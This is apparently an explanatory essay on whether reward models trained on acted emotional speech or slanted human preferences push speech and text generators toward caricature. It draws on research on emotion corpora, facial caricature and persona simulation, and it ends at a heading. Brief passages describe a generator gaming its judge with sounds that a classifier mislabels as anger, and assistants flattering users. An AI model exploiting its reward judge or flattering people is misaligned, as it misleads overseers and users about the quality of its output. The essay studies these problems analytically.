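# Reward models trained on exaggerated examples, and whether they push AI systems toward caricature

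## How judges train generators, and where their examples come from

Developers of AI systems that speak or write often finish training them with a judge, a model that scores each output, because it can give far more scores than people could. Judges of emotional speech have often learned from recordings of actors, and judges of written answers learn from people's choices between two texts. If these training examples exaggerate a quality such as anger or helpfulness, a system that learns to score well may become a caricature, showing stronger signs of that quality than real angry speech or helpful answers do.

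The speech generator EMORL-TTS is a simple case. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EMORL-TTS*, began with Spark-TTS, an existing text-to-speech system that, like a language model, predicts a sequence of codes from a sentence. A decoder turns these codes into audio. They first trained the system to imitate recordings of emotional speech. Then they gave it 1,000 English sentences from the internet, each with an emotion to express, and had it produce 16 versions of each. An emotion recogniser, a model that assigns an emotion label to a recording, labelled every version. A version gained 5 points if its label matched the requested emotion and lost 1 point if it didn't. Two other rewards, for the strength of the emotion and for the stress on particular words, were added to this score. The strength reward was for matching a requested level (weak, medium or strong), so stronger emotion did not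 always score higher. The training algorithm then adjusted the generator to make versions that scored above the average of their group of 16 more likely, and those below it less likely.

The emotion reward depends only on the recogniser's label. Tight, quiet anger and a bellow both earn 5 points if the recogniser labels them angry. Thirty listeners judged the results, but only after training.

The generator is the system that produces the output. During training it is also called the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over the possible outputs for a given prompt. A judge is any automatic scorer, such as the emotion recogniser or a chatbot prompted to grade answers. A judge whose score is used to train a generator is a reward model. The reference model is the generator as it was before training with rewards began, which for EMORL-TTS is the version that had only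 learned to imitate recordings.

### Turning choices into rewards

Labeling a written answer "good" is harder than labeling a clip "angry", so developers mostly ask people to compare answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two example answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. One names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other puts the same benefits in a numbered list. If an annotator prefers the list, the two answers become a preference pair, with the list as the chosen answer and the sentence as the rejected one.

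To get a score out of many such pairs, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Under this rule the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The reward model's score for A is r(A). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until it rates the answers people chose as the likely winners across the whole collection. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, the scale has no built-in maximum and no score at which an answer is good enough. A preference pair also records which answer won but not why. If the list was also the more accurate answer, developers can't tell from that pair whether people chose it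 for its accuracy or its format. They need other pairs in which accuracy and format vary separately.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the policy against this reward model. If reward were the only goal, the policy could drift anywhere that scores well, so the objective usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

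In this formula, x is the prompt, y is an output, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over those outputs, the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under the policy than under the reference model. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Li and colleagues used a β of 0.1, so an output that has become ten times more likely loses about 0.23 points. By comparison, their emotion reward differs by 6 points between a right label and a wrong one, though their algorithm also clips how far any one output can move the policy. EMORL-TTS is not RLHF in the strict sense, because its emotion reward comes from a recogniser rather than a model of human choices, but its objective has the same two parts.

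The penalty measures distance from the reference model, not from real speech, so a generator that already exaggerated before the rewards began is not penalized for continuing to exaggerate as much as it did. This makes the recordings doubly important, because they can shape both the reference model and the judge.

### Where emotional recordings come from

Researchers collect emotional recordings in three ways. For an acted corpus, they tell speakers which emotion to portray. For an induced corpus, they try to put people into an emotional state and then record them. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes MuSE, an induced corpus for which 28 University of Michigan students watched short emotional videos and answered evocative questions, once during final exams and once afterwards. For a spontaneous corpus, researchers gather recordings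 of emotion that arose without instruction. *MSP-IMPROV* (Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2017) mentions recordings from call centres and from a German television programme on which couples discussed their problems.

Acted corpora became common for reasons that have little to do with machine learning. Bänziger and Scherer point out in *Introducing the Geneva Multimodal Emotion Portrayal (GEMEP) Corpus* that strong emotions are uncommon and brief, that people tend to hold them back in company, and that they rarely occur where someone is ready to record them. Many researchers also study how people recognise emotion from a voice or a face, so they want examples near the prototype, the most recognisable form of the emotion, rather than one person's unusual way of expressing it. Experiments also need the same sentence repeated many times under the same conditions, which only a performer will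 do.

Acted recordings are also convenient because they come already labeled. A clip counts as angry because someone asked the actor for anger. Podcast clips need listeners to label them, and listeners disagree. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least five people rated every clip in this large collection of spontaneous speech, and that their agreement on the main emotion was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Busso and colleagues consider this high for natural speech and eight categories. Recordings from television or telephone lines also raise privacy and copyright problems, and nobody controls the microphone or background noise, whereas actors sign consent forms and record in a quiet studio.

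Six corpora supply most of the examples that matter for emotion judges in what follows.

- IEMOCAP: seven professional actors and three drama students, in pairs. Busso and Narayanan, in *Scripted dialogs versus improvisation*, put 55% of it down to short plays that the actors had rehearsed and 45% to improvisation on scenarios such as lost baggage or the death of a friend.
- RAVDESS: 24 professional actors from Toronto, two fixed sentences ("Kids are talking by the door" is one) and eight emotions, all but the neutral one at two strengths. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, also recorded the actors singing.
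- TESS: two actresses, aged 26 and 64, who said 200 different words after the phrase "Say the word", in seven emotions. Dupuis and Pichora-Fuller, in *Recognition of Emotional Speech for Younger and Older Talkers*, took about 20 hours over each of them.
- CREMA-D: 91 actors, 12 sentences and six emotions. Livingstone and Russo give its size as 7,442 clips, with ratings from 2,443 people recruited online.
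- ESD: ten English and ten Chinese speakers who each read the same 350 utterances in five emotions, in a studio. Zhou, Sisman and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional Voice Conversion*, built it for software that changes the emotion of a recording while keeping the words and the speaker.
- MSP-Podcast: 409 hours of clips, each between 2.75 and 11 seconds long, which Busso and colleagues cut from podcasts with more than 3,600 speakers.

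Of the six corpora, only IEMOCAP is partly improvised and only MSP-Podcast is spontaneous. However, Busso and Narayanan call IEMOCAP's improvised sessions "spontaneous", and Livingstone and Russo call RAVDESS "induced" because they told the actors to work themselves into the feeling before speaking. Both corpora are acted, because the performers were working towards an emotion that the researchers had set.

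The RAVDESS and TESS teams also filtered for clarity. Fifty-eight actors auditioned for RAVDESS, and the 24 with the best combined ratings for accuracy, intensity and genuineness came back to record. The instructions discouraged hamming by telling actors not to "indicate", theatre slang for performing untruthfully. The researchers then kept the two takes that conveyed each emotion most clearly. For TESS, three students and the experimenter each picked the take of every sentence that they found most representative of its emotion, then compared their picks to settle the final set. This filtering makes sense for a listening test, which needs recognisable emotions, but it also pulls a collection towards the prototype before any machine learning starts. Both collections are now used outside listening research. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Vocal Accords* reports that requests for TESS arrive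 as often as three to five times a week, some of them from companies such as Samsung.

Most podcast speech is emotionally neutral, so to build MSP-Podcast, Busso and colleagues ran emotion recognisers over millions of speech segments and sent the high-ranking ones to the raters. Only 28% of the finished corpus is labelled "neutral". Some of the recognisers had been trained on actors' speech from CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so acted examples influenced which podcast sentences were included, even though the podcast speakers were not acting for the researchers. The team used several kinds of model and more than 48 selection criteria to limit this bias.

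Studio and podcast corpora also differ in more than acting. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting synthetic emotional speech, notes that ESD contains read speech recorded in a controlled room, with repeated sentences, while MSP-Podcast contains natural speech recorded in varied rooms, without repeated sentences. The two corpora also draw on different populations of speakers. Any of these differences could explain why a recogniser behaves differently after training on one corpus rather than the other.

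### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that exaggerated examples produce caricatures rests on four premises.

1. The examples are exaggerated. The recordings that emotion judges learn from show emotion more strongly, or in a more stereotyped form, than people show it in ordinary life.
2. Judges learn the exaggeration, and so give higher scores to exaggerated instances than to ordinary ones.
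3. Optimisation carries the exaggeration into the policy, which ends up as exaggerated as the examples or goes beyond them.
4. The same happens with written answers whose preference data favour a style.

Busso and colleagues state the first premise when introducing MSP-Podcast, writing that actors given set sentences often produce exaggerated or stereotyped performances, which may bias the models that learn from them. They give this as the reason for building a corpus without actors, but do not measure the effect there. The *MSP-IMPROV* paper, which also has Carlos Busso as first author, follows earlier work by Douglas-Cowie and colleagues in attributing many faults of acted recordings to having someone read an isolated sentence with no partner or context, rather than to the use of actors as such. If that is right, the criticism applies to RAVDESS but may not apply to the improvised part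 of IEMOCAP, and "acted" is too broad a term for the first premise.

The second premise could fail even if the first holds. Suppose every angry clip in a corpus is shouted. A recogniser trained on that corpus might learn that louder means angrier, and give the loudest voice the best score. It might instead learn only to tell anger from sadness, and give much the same score to everything it classes as angry. Or it might fail to recognise quiet anger, which would push a generator away from quiet anger without rewarding ever louder shouting.

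EMORL-TTS complicates a test of the third premise because the recordings it imitated before receiving any reward included the English half of ESD. If its angry voice sounds overdone, imitation alone could be the cause, and the judge might have added nothing. Evidence for this premise therefore has to compare a generator before and after optimisation. The comparison should preferably use human listeners, because a policy can also raise its score through sounds that no person would hear as anger.

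The fourth premise moves from acted speech to written answers. Nobody asks the writer of an answer to act out helpfulness, so any slant has to come from annotators' choices between answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues study five features that might enter this way: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Each step of the argument must hold again for these features. Annotators' choices must lean towards a feature, the reward model must overvalue it, and the policy must then produce too much of it. "Too much" is harder to judge here than it is for a voice. Ordinary angry speech gives some standard for what an angry voice sounds like, but people may actually want the numbered list, in which case a reward model that favours it would correctly reflect their preferences.

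## What counts as caricature

A voice can have "too much" anger only relative to some right amount. Research on drawn faces has had a formula for this comparison since the 1980s. Susan Brennan's MIT graduate thesis, *Caricature Generator* (1982), introduced a program that turns a portrait into a caricature. *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) explains how it works. An operator marks 169 points on a photograph, and the program joins them into a drawing of 37 lines. The program aligns the drawing with a norm, an average face of the same sex, and measures how far each point lies from the matching point on the norm. It then increases each distance by a percentage that the user chooses, keeping the direction the same, so an unusually long nose gets much longer while a nearly average mouth hardly changes.

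$$\text{output} = \text{norm} + k \times (\text{instance} - \text{norm})$$

The instance is the real face, and k multiplies its differences from the average face. A k of 1 gives a faithful tracing, while a k of 1.5 makes every difference 50% larger. A k below 1 shrinks the differences and produces an "anticaricature", which looks more like the average face.

The same arithmetic works for a voice. Pitch variability is the standard deviation of a voice's fundamental frequency over an utterance, or roughly how much the voice moves up and down. Suppose it averages 30 Hz in neutral speech and 50 Hz in spontaneous angry speech (these figures are invented). A caricature of anger with a k of 1.5 then has a pitch variability of 30 + 1.5 × (50 − 30) = 60 Hz.

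A speech generator usually has no particular recording to distort, so k has to come from averages, with the formula turned round:

$$k = \frac{\text{average output} - \text{norm}}{\text{average real instance} - \text{norm}}$$

The value of k depends on which recordings count as real. Suppose the actors in a training corpus average 60 Hz when angry. A generator that copies them perfectly has a k of 1 against the corpus but 1.5 against spontaneous anger. If training with a judge then pushes the generator to 75 Hz, its k is 1.5 against the actors and 2.25 against spontaneous anger. The two exaggerations multiply, and comparing the generator only with its training data misses the actors' exaggeration.

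Each feature of a voice also has its own k, since a generator might exaggerate pitch but not loudness. *Improved Automatic Caricature by Feature Normalization and Exaggeration* (Mo, Lewis and Neumann, 2004) describes a version of the face program that applies k only to features at least two standard deviations from the average. If a generator exaggerated selectively like this, the average k across all features could look almost normal.

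### Easier to recognise, less like a real face

To find out whether people remember faces in exaggerated form, Rhodes and colleagues showed 20 psychology graduate students at Stanford drawings of people from their own department. The students named caricatures faster than faithful drawings, but not more accurately. When they answered correctly, they took an average of 3.2 seconds to name a caricature with a k of 1.5, 6.4 seconds for a faithful drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature with a k of 0.5. They correctly named only 33% of the caricatures, 38% of the faithful drawings and 27% of the anticaricatures, differences small enough to be chance.

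When the students picked the best likeness of each person, their choices averaged a k of about 1.16, which fell between the nearest drawings they saw, at 1 and 1.25. In a second experiment, 20 undergraduates who didn't know the people compared the drawings with photographs that were either in front of them or had just been put away. They rated the faithful drawings highest, at 4.12 on average, while the caricatures with a k of 1.25 averaged 3.29. Rhodes and colleagues noted that caricatures look less like real faces, because strong exaggeration can push an eye above its eyebrow or part of the lower lip above the upper one.

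Later research has not settled whether memory exaggerates. Bülthoff and Zhao (2019) cite studies on both sides, including several in which the distinctive features of familiar faces seemed weaker in memory than in life. One of those is Benson and Perrett's *Perception and Recognition of Photographic Quality Facial Caricatures* (1991), which used distorted photographs of famous people instead of line drawings. *Coding Spatial Variations in Faces and Simple Shapes*, a later paper with Rhodes as first author, offers another explanation, which needs no stored average. It represents each face as a point in a space of measurements, where faces are most crowded near the middle. A caricature moves a face outwards, where there are fewer similar faces to confuse it with. By the same reasoning, an emotion recogniser might label exaggerated anger more easily without having learned anything about how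 people normally speak.

The finding that recognisability and realism diverged is more useful for judges. A score for how clearly a voice conveys anger, like the label that trained EMORL-TTS, can't replace a score for how much the voice sounds like an angry person.

### A real trait in the wrong place

Suppose a voice assistant sobs while reporting that a parcel will be a day late. If it sobs exactly as grieving people do, it has a k of 1 against recordings of grief, but most listeners would still call it overdone. Caricature therefore needs a second sense, which is showing a category's distinguishing features where real instances would not show them.

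Calculating k for late parcels alone doesn't help if people report them in a neutral voice, because the real instance and the norm are then the same and the formula divides by zero. The problem with the sobbing voice shows up when situations are compared. People sound different when they report a late parcel than when they report a death in the family, but the sobbing voice stays the same.

An assistant that flatters everyone equally is a harder case, because its average level of praise can match that of teachers. Suppose teachers' praise rates 8 out of 10 for strong essays and 2 out of 10 for weak ones, while the assistant's rates 5 for both. With equal numbers of strong and weak essays, both average 5. The assistant is still a caricature of an encouraging teacher when it responds to weak essays, and it praises strong ones too little.

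### Prototypes, collapse, tricks and requested theatre

A prototype is the most typical angry voice, so its k is near 1. A generator that produces only that voice has little spread, and this loss of variety across a whole set of outputs is called mode collapse. Neither a prototype nor mode collapse requires exaggeration. To continue the invented example, suppose real angry clips average 50 Hz with a standard deviation of 12 Hz, and the norm is still 30 Hz.

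| Generated angry clips | Average | Standard deviation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| As varied as real ones | 50 Hz | 12 Hz | Faithful |
| The typical angry voice every time | 50 Hz | 2 Hz | Prototype, mode collapse |
| Every real clip exaggerated by half | 60 Hz | 18 Hz | Caricature |
| One exaggerated voice every time | 60 Hz | 2 Hz | Caricature, mode collapse |

The third row has more spread than real speech because the formula multiplies every clip's distance from the norm, which also multiplies the differences between clips. A generator that caricatures can therefore produce more varied speech than people do, so variety alone doesn't rule out caricature.

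Caricature exaggerates features of real emotional speech, and people recognise the emotion in it at least as readily as in an ordinary voice. A voice that clicks because a classifier happens to label clicks as anger shows a different fault, called artefact exploitation. Clicks are not an exaggerated feature of angry speech, and listeners don't hear them as anger.

Whether a radio-drama villain's voice counts as caricature depends on what the user asked for. Someone who requests a cackling villain should get one, and the right comparison is with villains in radio plays, not with unpleasant people in real life. By that standard, the voice may have a k of 1. It becomes a caricature if it is more exaggerated than those villains, or if the user asked for something that doesn't call for a villain, such as a weather forecast.

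A single bulleted answer is weak evidence of caricature, because some content, such as assembly instructions, suits a list and a person might well have written it that way. Better evidence would be a pattern, such as an assistant using lists for most questions when good human writers use them for few, or answering questions like "Should I call my sister back?" with five bullets. Even then, a k above 1 only describes the output, and readers who like lists may not mind it.

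### Caricature in simulated people

The most direct attempts to measure caricature in text come from research on personas. Social scientists have tried replacing survey participants with language models prompted to answer as, say, a conservative or an 80-year-old. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a test for whether such answers are caricatures. Their definition comes from earlier writing on drawn caricature. It requires both exaggeration and individuation, meaning that the features still single out the subject, so a complete distortion doesn't qualify.

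To measure individuation, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 comments on a topic as a given persona and 100 more as "a person". Another model converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the embeddings to tell the two groups apart and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 50% would mean the persona made no detectable difference.

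Being distinguishable is not enough, since a conservative and a liberal should differ on abortion. The exaggeration score is meant to show whether the persona has crowded out the topic. It needs two reference sets: comments by the persona with no topic, and comments on the topic by "a person". Words that are significantly more common in one set than in the other mark the two ends of an axis, with the persona at one end and the topic at the other. Let s be the average similarity between a set of comments and this axis, higher towards the persona end. Then:

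$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s(\text{persona on topic}) - s(\text{"person" on topic})}{s(\text{persona, no topic}) - s(\text{"person" on topic})}$$

This formula has the same form as the one for k, where 1 means faithful, but the scale here has a different meaning. A score of 0 means the comments are as much about the topic as an unspecified person's, and 1 means they resemble what the model writes for the persona when given no topic. The score is therefore closer to measuring caricature in the second sense, a trait in the wrong place.

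In simulated online forums, GPT-4 exaggerated most on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, and less on specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores, while "man" and "woman" had some of the lowest. When asked to comment on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, the model wrote about identity and activism. The classifier did better than chance for every persona. In simulated interviews its accuracy was above 95%, so individuation scores there barely differed between personas.

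The test uses no comments from real people, which is a large gap. It measures comments only against GPT-4's own versions of the persona and of "a person". Cheng and colleagues point out that the simulated women got low scores even though their comments included stereotypes, such as delight at a new vacuum cleaner. The method has since become a standard exercise. *Shachi (2025)*, a framework for simulations with language models, includes a reproduction of it with GPT-3.5. The reproduction shows that others can repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the score tracks how real people write.

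### Comparisons with real people

*Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared free-text answers from 3,200 people of 16 demographic identities with answers from four models told to answer as people with those identities. The models' answers were less varied for nearly every group on nearly every measure. When 100 answers from GPT-4 were sorted into five categories, they typically covered only three. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting didn't fix this, because its text became incoherent before its opinions became as diverse as people's.

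That is mode collapse, which could happen without exaggeration. But Wang and colleagues also asked people to imitate groups they didn't belong to, and for some identities the models' answers resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers. When speaking about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect was clear for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, but nearly absent when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

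Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, come closest to calculating k. They took survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and asked models where each party stands. They then fitted this equation:

$$\text{predicted} = (1+\gamma)\times\text{actual} - \gamma\times\text{actual for the rival party}$$

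This can be rearranged into Brennan's formula, with the rival party as the norm and k equal to 1 + γ. On political questions, the average k was 1.89 for GPT-4, 2.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and 1.59 for Llama 3 8B. Human guessers also exaggerated, with a k of 1.44. The models exaggerated less on questions about moral values, where Llama 3 8B produced an anticaricature, with a k of 0.67.

These figures are rough. The standard deviations are often as large as γ, perhaps because k becomes unstable when the parties barely differ, since the formula then divides by a small number. The comparison is also slightly unfair because the survey respondents placed themselves, while the models placed "the Democratic Party", and a party can be more extreme than its voters.

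Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) made a tighter comparison in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*. They had six models impersonate 1,186 real users of X and reply to the same posts those users had answered. About 13% of the human replies contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, compared with more than 49% of Mistral's replies when it had each user's biography and 30 past posts. Some political symbols were inflated much more. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in the real ones. Because the human and model replies come from the same users, real or impersonated, and answer the same posts, this is good evidence of exaggeration in the first sense.

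The evidence is mixed on whether more information about a person reduces caricature or makes it worse. When DeepSeek was told only that a user was politically neutral, 71% of its replies were neutral. When it was given the user's posts to imitate, the figure fell to 13%. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, likewise found that richer descriptions made simulated people less distinct from one another. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found the opposite. It reports that more detailed and realistic profiles bring the spread of personalities closer to that of real people, and it attributes most reported distortions to too little detail. These studies measure different things, and a simulated population could have a realistic mix of personalities while its members still overuse emojis.

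The choice of details in a prompt may matter more than their number. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from an American election survey and asked each one how warmly it felt towards both parties, from 0 to 100. The gap between the parties was 15 points wider than among the survey's respondents. Deleting only the lines about whom the persona "loves" and "hates" removed the extra 15 points. Part of the exaggeration came from the wording, since Michailidis and colleagues had turned any rating of 10 or below into "hate". But they also suspect that a model treats every line of a persona as an instruction that always applies, whereas a survey respondent may hold a view and rarely think about it. On a simulated social network, the full personas formed almost no ties with supporters of the other party. Adding "You love soccer" or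 "You hate soccer" to each persona left them just as divided by party. When the political lines were also deleted, the personas began to sort themselves by their view of soccer instead.

Personas can also become too weak. *Back in Style (2026)* mentions studies in which they slid back into a default assistant voice over a long conversation, which corresponds to k falling below 1. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training with rewards. They show that language models caricature people on request, which might come from their original training text, later training or the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that even a model whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data flattened groups.

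### Measurable signs

The first sign of caricature is a shift past the human average on features that researchers choose in advance, such as pitch variability or the share of answers with a list. The human examples should match the generated ones in wording and situation, and for emotional speech they should not come from actors, or the comparison will hide the actors' exaggeration. Researchers also have to measure the model's output as well as its self-reports. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation (2026)* found that simulated students given no particular traits reported moderate signs of ADHD when asked, but barely showed them in their work.

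The next sign to look for is a change in how much the model's outputs vary. Less variety than among people points to mode collapse, while uniform exaggeration would produce more variety and a shifted average. Spread alone can't establish caricature, but it helps show which kind of distortion is present.

Listeners or readers should also rate overacting, separately from naturalness. A flat robotic voice sounds unnatural without being overacted, while a ham actor recorded in a good studio sounds entirely human but is still overacting. A single question about quality or naturalness mixes the two. It is also useful to ask listeners which emotion they hear, because this exposes tricks like the clicking voice.

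Insensitivity to context takes the most work to test, because people and the generator must respond to the same range of situations, from the late parcel to the death in the family. The test compares how much their responses change between situations. According to *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models (2026)*, the personality that a model's dialogue conveys shifts with its assigned role and style even when the personality description stays the same, so some change is not enough to rule out insensitivity. A voice that is only slightly less distressed by the parcel than by the death still changes far less than a person would.

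## Whether acted emotion is stereotyped

Testing the first premise requires the same scene from someone who lived it and someone who acted it. In *Emotions and Speech*, Williams and Stevens (1972) compared the radio announcer who reported the crash of the airship Hindenburg with an actor who re-enacted the report. Strong emotion usually raises a voice's pitch and makes it more variable, and both effects were larger in the actor's version. By that measure, the actor's k was above 1. But comparing one announcer with one actor can't separate the effect of acting from ordinary differences between two people's voices. Williams and Stevens also found that the signs of an emotion sometimes varied between speakers.

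In 2007 Laukka and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing actors with themselves. *How we are not equally competent* (Audibert, Aubergé and Rilliard, 2008) describes how the recordings were made. French actors spoke short commands, such as the names of colours, to what they believed was a language course with speech recognition. An experimenter was controlling the program and rigged the results, first to please the actors and then to upset them. Straight afterwards the actors repeated the same words, with instructions to express each feeling just as they had felt it during the task. Listeners rated 193 of these recordings, from six actors, and heard more intense emotion in the acted versions.

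Audibert and colleagues then played 24 pairs of acted and spontaneous versions to 33 other listeners. With sound alone, 79% of the listeners picked out the spontaneous version more than half the time. Listeners tended to do better on pairs that differed more in intensity, but intensity can't have been the only clue. One actress's acted irritation had scored 17% higher for intensity than her real irritation, yet listeners identified the real one only 41% of the time.

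Barkhuysen and colleagues found in 2007 that acted emotion came across as more extreme than emotion brought on by reading. Some speakers read aloud 40 sentences that grew steadily gloomier or more cheerful, up to "God I feel great!" This is the Velten technique, which psychologists use to put the reader into the matching mood. Other speakers acted the opposite emotion, reading gloomy sentences joyfully or cheerful ones as if depressed. *On the Role of Acting Skills* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2008) compared actors with students and university staff who had no acting experience. Forty viewers watched each person's last sentence without sound and rated the mood from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Speakers who had read neutral sentences averaged 3.56.

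| Speakers | Positive mood | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Not acting | 4.69 | 3.29 |
| Non-actors, acting | 4.70 | 2.89 |
| Experienced actors, acting | 5.71 | 2.40 |

With the neutral speakers as the norm, the actors' k is 1.9 for positive moods and 4.3 for negative ones, compared with 1.0 and 2.5 for the non-actors. Krahmer and Swerts had expected the actors to be more realistic. The 4.3 is only a rough figure, because reading gloomy sentences barely changed people's faces and the formula therefore divides by a very small number. The actors also had to work against the words they were reading, which may have led them to push harder. These ratings are of faces, but Krahmer and Swerts report that Czech listeners, who knew no Dutch, also found the acted voices stronger in a sound-only test, though the difference was smaller than for faces.

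These results fit a wider criticism that staged expressions are stereotyped, exaggerated and more intense than spontaneous ones. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (2015), by Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, attributes this criticism to the speech researcher Anton Batliner, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others. The criticism is more widespread than the evidence for it. For example, *Introducing the Oxford Vocal (OxVoc) Sounds database*, which presents a collection of non-acted sounds such as infants' cries, describes acted expressions as exaggerated and extreme, citing Laukka's and Barkhuysen's groups.

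### Re-enacted radio interviews

Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011), in *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences*, objected to the design of both 2007 experiments. A rigged language course or a list of gloomy sentences may produce only mild feelings, and people who know they are being observed may hide even those. The acted versions would then sound intense only because the real emotion was weak. This objection is weaker against Laukka's experiment, because those actors were told to reproduce what they had just felt, however mild it was, and they still exaggerated it.

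To find stronger emotion, Jürgens and her co-authors searched a radio archive in Hamburg for interviews in which people spoke with anger, fear, sadness or joy, including parents talking about the death of a child. From these they cut 80 fragments whose words gave no hint of the emotion, such as "read it again". Forty-two actors, most of them professionals, then performed the interviews from transcripts, with a description of each situation. The actors didn't know which few words the researchers would use. The team recorded 30 of the re-enactments outdoors because 35 of the original interviews had been outdoors.

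Jürgens and colleagues expected the actors to sound more aroused, with higher pitch, faster speech and more energy at high frequencies. They found no difference in average pitch or speed. Several features of the actors' vowels, including weaker high frequencies, suggested a breathier voice rather than greater arousal. Only pitch variability matched the prediction, at about 8 Hz higher in the acted fragments. The researchers concluded that acting changes the voice in a general way, whatever the emotion, rather than exaggerating each emotion's own features.

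They acknowledged a weakness in that conclusion. The vowels they measured lasted 0.08 seconds on average, and they found no reliable difference between the four emotions in either acted or real speech. Measurements that don't distinguish anger from sadness can't show whether actors exaggerate the difference between them.

The 2015 experiment was better suited to answering the question. Jürgens and colleagues kept the 80 interview fragments and the actors' versions, and added 80 versions by 39 people without professional acting training, including students and teachers. Each listener heard 60 of the 240 clips, with no wording repeated, and judged which of four emotions each clip expressed and whether it was authentic or acted. The paper reports 228 listeners, but its breakdowns by sex, occupation and age each add up to 128, which also matches its figure of 32 listeners per clip.

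| | Authentic | Actors | Non-actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch variability | 23.2 Hz | 31.0 Hz | 33.1 Hz |
| Emotion recognised correctly | 46% | 45% | 43% |
| Judged to be authentic | 72.7% | 42.5% | 50.9% |

Overall, listeners recognised emotion about equally well in the speech of actors, non-actors and interviewees, and did better than the 25% expected from guessing. If acting worked like Brennan's caricature program, it would enlarge whatever sets an emotion apart, and acted emotion should have been easier to recognise. This time average pitch did vary with emotion and was highest for anger, but all three groups varied it in much the same way.

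The results differed by emotion. Listeners recognised the professional actors' anger better than real anger, but their joy and sadness less well than real joy and sadness. The results for anger and sadness match an earlier experiment with the same interviews and actors, in which listeners in Germany, Romania and Indonesia responded alike. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that pitch variability is responsible. Varied pitch is a sign of anger and flat pitch a sign of sadness, so if acting makes pitch more varied for every emotion, it will make anger easier to recognise and sadness harder. In terms of k, the same shift would move anger past the real average and sadness back towards neutral speech. An actor who caricatured sadness would sound flatter than a sad person. The explanation doesn't work for joy, which also tends to have a varied pitch but was recognised less well when acted. The researchers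 also couldn't test it directly, because the interviewees said different words for each emotion and pitch variability depends heavily on the words.

The rise from 23 to 31 Hz isn't enough to work out k, because nobody recorded the speakers in a neutral state. If neutral speech varied by 10 Hz, the actors' k would be about 1.6. If it varied by 18 Hz, k would be about 2.5. But if the actors' neutral speech varied by 8 Hz more than other people's, they didn't exaggerate the emotion at all. That last possibility is serious, because both actors and non-actors worked from a printed text they hadn't learned by heart, while the interviewees were talking freely. Jürgens and colleagues say that the livelier pitch may come from reading aloud rather than from acting.

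Training did make some difference. The professionals' vowels differed from those of both other groups, which Jürgens and colleagues attribute to speech training. Listeners couldn't identify the non-actors' anger, fear and joy as acted better than chance. The researchers therefore recommend non-actors as the closest substitute when real emotion can't be recorded. Krahmer and Swerts also found that experienced actors were further from real emotion than untrained speakers.

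Jürgens and colleagues reject the view that acted expressions are necessarily stereotyped caricatures, but their actors worked under conditions that discouraged overacting. The actors were told to avoid their stage voice and to imagine themselves in the situation. They performed a long passage with a story behind it, from which the researchers took excerpts averaging 1.9 seconds that the actors had no reason to stress. The emotion was faint in every group, and listeners recognised it 45% of the time. In a 2001 study by Scherer and colleagues, where actors had to put an emotion into a single sentence, the rate was 66% across several cultures. In their 2011 paper, Jürgens and colleagues say that asking for one emotion in one particular utterance is a good way to get an exaggerated one. RAVDESS, TESS and CREMA-D all consist of short, fixed utterances spoken in a requested emotion. The radio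 experiments show that people can act without much exaggeration, but they don't show that the actors in these corpora did.

### Stronger, or only different?

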